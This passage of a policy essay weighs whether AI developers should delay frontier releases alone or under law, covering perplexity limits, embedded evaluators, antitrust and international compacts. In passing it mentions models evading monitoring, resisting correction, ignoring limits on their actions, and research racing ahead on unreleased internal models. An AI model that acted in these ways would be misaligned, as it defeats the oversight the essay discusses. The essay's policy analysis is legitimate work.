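Amodei's best evidence for a "Race to the Top" is that companies copy responsible practices after losing recruits to competitors that have them. This is plausible for safeguards such as better monitoring, because a developer can add them while still selling its model, and may win customers who care about security. But a developer that copies a delay loses sales for as long as the delay lasts.

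The events of 2026 mostly fit this pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic both built systems that watch their models during training and can stop suspicious activity, and both asked METR to help review their incidents. Amodei writes that the White House accord signed in September also encouraged companies to accept embedded evaluators. Because the two companies faced the same problem, they might have done some of this without imitating each other. Still, there is much more evidence of convergence on safeguards than on delay.

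When rivals copy a developer's safeguards, the race does not necessarily become safer overall. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. In his view, the first does not make up for the second if even the best safeguards are still inadequate.

The record is too short to rule out that delays sometimes work. Suppose Mythos Preview and OpenAI's August slowdown both count as failures to make a rival wait. Suppose also that a delay persuades rivals one time in three, the break-even chance in the earlier example where rivals had nearly equivalent models. Two failures in a row would still happen 44% of the time (⅔ × ⅔), and it would take about eight in a row to bring that chance below 5%. Circumstances have also changed so much since GPT-2 that older cases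 are weak evidence about a trillion-dollar company in 2026.

### Other reasons to slow down

Fear of regulation is a good explanation for the September statements. Berkowitz notes that they came 51 days before the midterm elections, when legislators were pressing for action and Senator Bernie Sanders was seeking to ban the most advanced AI. A company that expects restraints may prefer to propose them itself. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, their statements were a bid for regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop".

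Anthropic's training delay partly meets that challenge. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post observed that the delay ends in January, when a new and less friendly Congress takes its seats. That timing gives sceptics some reason for doubt, but it fits a sincere delay just as well.

A shortage of computing power could also look like caution. Large models take a lot of computing power to run, so a company without enough chips might limit access to one and cite safety. The Mythos Preview system card gives only safety as the reason for limiting access. The general release of Fable 5 nine weeks later shows that Anthropic could eventually serve a similar model widely, but not whether it could have done so in April. Outsiders would need figures on its spare capacity to know.

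The training delay raises a similar doubt. One reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would spend the six weeks refining them, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would probably provoke a whistleblower. The embedded evaluators are a better check, since their job, according to Amodei's September essay, is to verify the company's safety commitments. If they confirmed that a run had been ready to start in November, the compute explanation would be much less convincing.

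Critics have also suspected Anthropic of using warnings for commercial gain. According to a timeline from The Next Web, the company filed confidentially for a share sale on June 1, called for a coordinated slowdown on June 5 and released Fable 5 on June 9. The newsletter post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports suspicions that the company wanted to build a "moat" against competitors and that its warnings about Mythos helped raise its valuation. The post's own argument is based on the dates and makes no claim about motives.

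This suspicion is more plausible for warnings than for costly delays. Martin notes that AI shares fell after the September announcements, which suggests that investors did not see a slowdown as good news. A company could still calculate that a six-week delay would earn enough trust from customers and officials to be worthwhile. If that proved correct, rivals would have a commercial reason to copy the delay, whatever Anthropic's motive.

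## Whether a binding law would solve the problem of rivals

A developer that delays a release alone can lose customers to a rival that does not. If a law made every developer wait for the same test, none could gain by skipping it. Supporters of a government power to block releases therefore often argue that it would also settle the dispute over whether a developer should delay when its rivals do not. Karpf makes a version of this argument. He thinks an unregulated race for market share and investors' money is likely to produce the worst outcomes, and that regulation can change which behaviour is profitable.

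### Applying the decision rule to a law

In the earlier example, a dangerous kind of model would cause harm of 10 and a delay would cost 4. Rivals accounted for 0.9 of the harm, so a developer that waited alone would avoid only 1. Suppose American rivals account for 0.6 of the harm and foreign rivals for 0.3. A law that held back every American model would avoid 10 × (0.1 + 0.6) = 7.

Under the law, each developer loses fewer customers because only foreign rivals can take them, but users lose more because they can't switch to another new American model while they wait. The total cost could therefore be well above 4, and the law would still be worthwhile if the cost stayed below 7.

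This calculation assumes that the law treats all American developers alike, that its test finds the danger, and that foreign developers do not react. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the cost at 4.

| What happens | Harm avoided | Worth a cost of 4? |
|---|---|---|
| One developer waits alone | 1 | No |
| The law holds back every American model | 7 | Yes |
| The law misses half of the harm from American rivals | 4 | Break-even |
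| Every American model waits for its result, but the test catches only 40% of the danger | 2.8 | No |
| Foreign developers cause 50% more harm than before | 5.5 | Yes |
| Foreign developers cause twice as much harm as before | 4 | Break-even |

Unequal treatment could come from favouritism, an exemption for small companies, or an ordinary queue. If officials take 30 days to review one company's model and 90 to review its rival's, the first company gets a two-month head start. Even a uniform delay tends to keep the companies in their existing order, and Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it down. Anthropic's lead is a reason to examine the details of Amodei's plan closely, but it does not make a dangerous model any safer to release.

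If every model has to wait for its test result, the test must catch about 57% of the danger for the law to break even. Nobody knows whether real tests would do that well. In November the UK's AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

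Foreign developers could cause more harm if they gained revenue and users from customers tired of waiting for American models, or if they rushed to take the lead. But foreign governments might copy the law instead. If there were a 50% chance that they copied it and their developers then waited too, the expected harm avoided would rise from 7 to 8.5.

### Is the American lead long enough?

A foreign developer's potential gain from an American delay depends on how far behind it is. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. That estimate is almost a year old, and AI has advanced faster since, so the gap today could be quite different.

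A 90-day review would cut a seven-month lead to about four months. Reviewing every release would not necessarily shorten the lead further each time, because a developer can work on its next model while officials examine the current one. Delays to training, however, add up, so a law that postponed two successive training runs by three months each would use up six of the seven months.

Amodei rejects a complete halt, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But according to Mowshowitz's summary, he also thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He would protect that lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips, and he supports three bills for that purpose.

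Lifland argues that domestic measures are not enough, because making the risk very small would probably take many years of slowdown and the American lead is much shorter than that. Lifland does not believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping them. Lifland wants much more restraint than Amodei does and concludes that the United States must try to negotiate it with China, so this argument differs from the familiar warning that regulation will let China win.

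The two men disagree mostly about how much time alignment needs. Even one of the extra years Amodei hoped for in September is longer than a seven-month lead, so his plan would need either chip restrictions to widen the lead or a Chinese slowdown. A short review of one release needs neither, so Lifland's objection is much stronger against a plan to solve alignment at home than against a law on releases.

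### Reaching foreign developers

A country can apply its law to foreign companies that do business there. The EU's AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. An American law could forbid a Chinese developer to sell access to an untested model in the United States, and forbid American cloud companies to host it. It could not stop the developer from releasing the model in China, and a criminal there could use it against American targets.

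Open weights weaken a market-access rule further. Once a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, an attacker can run the model privately, and a ban would mainly affect businesses that obey the law. Holding back an American model because of its hacking ability then helps only until an equally capable open model appears.

A foreign rival could download an American open-weight model on the day of its release and build on it. An American developer that published its best model would therefore give away the lead that was supposed to allow time for caution. A law that let the government block publication of the weights would protect that lead as well as the public.

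Belfield proposes that an International AI Agency, modelled on the body that inspects nuclear facilities, certify each country's rules for frontier AI. Countries without certified rules could not import the most advanced chips. This could give governments a strong incentive to adopt such rules, because only one to three companies in the world can carry out many of the steps in making these chips, whereas each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

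Inspectors could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that did not respond in time might be in use for a secret training run. But Belfield concedes that the whole plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, reduced the need for large concentrations of chips. He also expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

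Some people in China support testing models before release. Employees of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax contributed to the report by Qiao and colleagues, which recommends testing for dangerous abilities before deployment, against thresholds set in advance, wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends that countries coordinate how they verify safety commitments. The report does not represent those companies or China, so it is not a promise from either, but it is a better starting point for talks than outright opposition would be.

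### How a release rule could move the race indoors

While officials block a model's release, its developer can still use it to build a successor. If the model doubles the speed of the developer's research, the developer would complete a year's worth of research during a six-month block, using a model that outsiders have never seen. Rivals that suspected this would want to do the same.

The law could therefore shift competition to unreleased models. A release rule does little to prevent loss of control, and this shift could also make it harder to see. Companies already have good commercial reasons to use their best models internally, and a release rule would strengthen that incentive.

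Amodei's November essay proposes five principles for a federal law, and most of them would also apply inside the company:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would examine frontier models.
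- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them, as Anthropic already does.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
- **Pacing the frontier.** Capabilities would advance only as fast as protections. Amodei favours blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security.

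Amodei would let the government block internal training and use as well as releases, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland expects constant arguments over this power because the science of risk assessment is so weak, but still supports it as better than trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

Lifland also likes the waiting period but thinks it should be longer. According to the AI Futures Project's modelling, a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are middle estimates from very wide ranges. They assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement, however small, which Lifland calls generous.

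Amodei's version covers only models with *significantly* greater capabilities. A company could therefore make ten improvements of 3% each and end up 34% ahead without having to wait. Legislators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed its waiting period, instead of with the one just before it.

Lifland thinks a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research is more promising than blocking models that lack adequate safeguards. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge whether a model is safe. But companies could still get more out of the same chips as algorithms improved, so officials might have to lower the cap repeatedly.

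Both kinds of limit need embedded evaluators to check them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests what they could track: how much AI research is automated, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. If a company moved much of its computing power from customers to research while a model awaited approval, evaluators would have a sign that the race was continuing inside companies.

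### OpenAI's proposed limits and the trouble with perplexity

Developers could also agree on limits without waiting for Congress. On November 30, OpenAI proposed limits that would rise over time, but developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. The blogger Stephen Downes regards this as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh if each limit holds until the safeguards are ready, but a company that judged its own safeguards could lift its own limit.

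OpenAI suggested setting the limit by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A model that gives every correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. Better prediction means lower perplexity, so developers would agree not to go below a set figure. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that they keep to this limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard.

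Perplexity reflects what a model has learned regardless of how many chips its developer used, so it captures efficiency gains that a cap on computing power would miss. Pachocki also published OpenAI's measurements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as saying that publishing them gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but that the need for shared safety measures mattered more.

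Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's measurements and welcoming the idea of shared measures. But he thinks basing a limit on perplexity has serious drawbacks. Perplexity doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same perplexity, although they scored 127 and 149 on a general scale of ability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored only 137, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). A limit on perplexity could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

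Kaplan also objects that a company could worsen its model's perplexity without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a model could surely be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would understate its ability.

Kaplan's third objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faults in its training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Companies could also use the time to invent better training methods and advance quickly once the limit rose.

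These objections are persuasive against using perplexity as the *only* limit. Pachocki had proposed combining it with other measurements, and acknowledged that it misses progress outside the first stage of training and is hard to compare between companies. Kaplan wants to add measures of a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Larsen and his colleagues think perplexity limits would help, but less than other ways of slowing progress.

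To verify a perplexity limit, evaluators would have to test every company's model on the same unpublished text before reinforcement learning began. They would also need access to the training process to check that nobody had deliberately worsened the score. It would be harder to decide when developers could monitor their models well enough for the limit to be raised, because there is no agreed test for that.

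### The Manchester Compact

An agreement among companies would cover only those that joined. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants governments to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies that includes both the United States and China. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

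None of the four sets a limit on capability or specifies when a government should stop a release. The compact could therefore make developers in different countries more open without making them delay releases. The AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and these could be more precise.

Each guardrail would need a different kind of verification. Outsiders can check that a developer has published a risk report, but they need access to its internal records to know whether the report omits an incident. To check that people can step in when AI goes wrong, testers would have to see whether a model resists or evades correction. The institute's warning suggests that they cannot yet do this reliably for stronger systems. China and the United States would also have to let foreign experts into their companies, or trust each other's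 inspectors.

OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, similarly calls for national and international standards that fit together, with common measurements and incident reports. Shared measurements would not bind anyone, but they would help each government tell whether another country's developers were holding back releases. The White House has also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help both countries contain an accident, but neither could use it to verify a delay.

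### Could a joint delay be illegal?

Companies that agree to delay releases could break antitrust law, which protects competition. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and American courts are especially strict when competitors agree to fix prices or limit what they sell. If four leading developers promised one another not to release new models for 90 days, a customer could argue that they had agreed to limit what they sell.

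A good motive might not protect developers from antitrust law if they agree to delay releases. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose rules stopped members from competing on price, rejecting its defence that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. Judges are more lenient towards shared technical standards, so an agreement on how to test models would be legally safer than an agreement on when to release them.

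Companies could try to avoid the problem by setting their limits separately. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal this way, with each developer adopting common limits for itself. But a court might still find an agreement if the companies negotiated the figures first, or if each promised to hold back only if the others did. This kind of conditional promise best protects a developer from being undercut, yet it is also among the most legally risky.

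A statute that required the delay would remove most of the antitrust risk, because a company that obeys the law has not made a deal with its competitors. Congress could instead exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. It would have to write the exemption narrowly, or the leading companies could use safety as an excuse to keep selling old models at high prices. Congress could limit how long any delay lasted, put officials in the companies' meetings and forbid the companies to discuss prices or customers.

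### Is passing the test enough?

Even with a law in place, a developer would have to decide whether to release a model that had passed. Amodei thinks a company should remain liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care, even if it complied with every AI regulation. He also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can mostly exceed. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but doubts that liability alone can make companies careful enough. Under Amodei's approach, passing would help a developer defend itself in court but would not settle the case.

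The developer may also know something that the test missed. Suppose its staff discover, after the test, that a model that passed sometimes ignores limits on what it may do. They estimate a 10% chance that this fault will cause harm of 50, so the expected harm is 5. If no other model has the fault, rivals' releases would not cause that harm. A delay that causes a loss of 4 is then worthwhile, even though the law allows the release and every rival goes ahead.

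If all the approved models share the fault, the developer may prevent very little harm by delaying alone. It would do more good by telling the regulator, which could hold back every model at once. This works only if the regulator can reopen its decisions. A developer might keep quiet because its own model would also be delayed, but embedded evaluators could still report the fault.

A developer whose model passed would also still decide how widely to release it. It could start with a small group of users, or keep the weights private even if the law allowed it to publish them. These limits would set it back less than a full delay, so it could be more careful than the law required even while its rivals did only the minimum.
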